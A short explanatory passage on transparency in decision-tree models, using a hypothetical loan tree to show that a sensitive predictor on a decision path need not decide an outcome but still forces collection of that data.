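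Transparency in practice therefore depends on what the owner of a tree publishes. A list of predictors is less informative than the tree itself, because the tree may not split on every predictor listed. Even if the tree splits on a sensitive predictor, that predictor may not have affected a given decision.

If the loan tree first tested for a serious illness instead of an existing loan, the healthy 24-year-old's path would include the health test, but the minimal sufficient reason for the refusal would still be age alone. The lender could truthfully say that health had not decided the case, but it would still have had to collect health data from every applicant because that test comes first.
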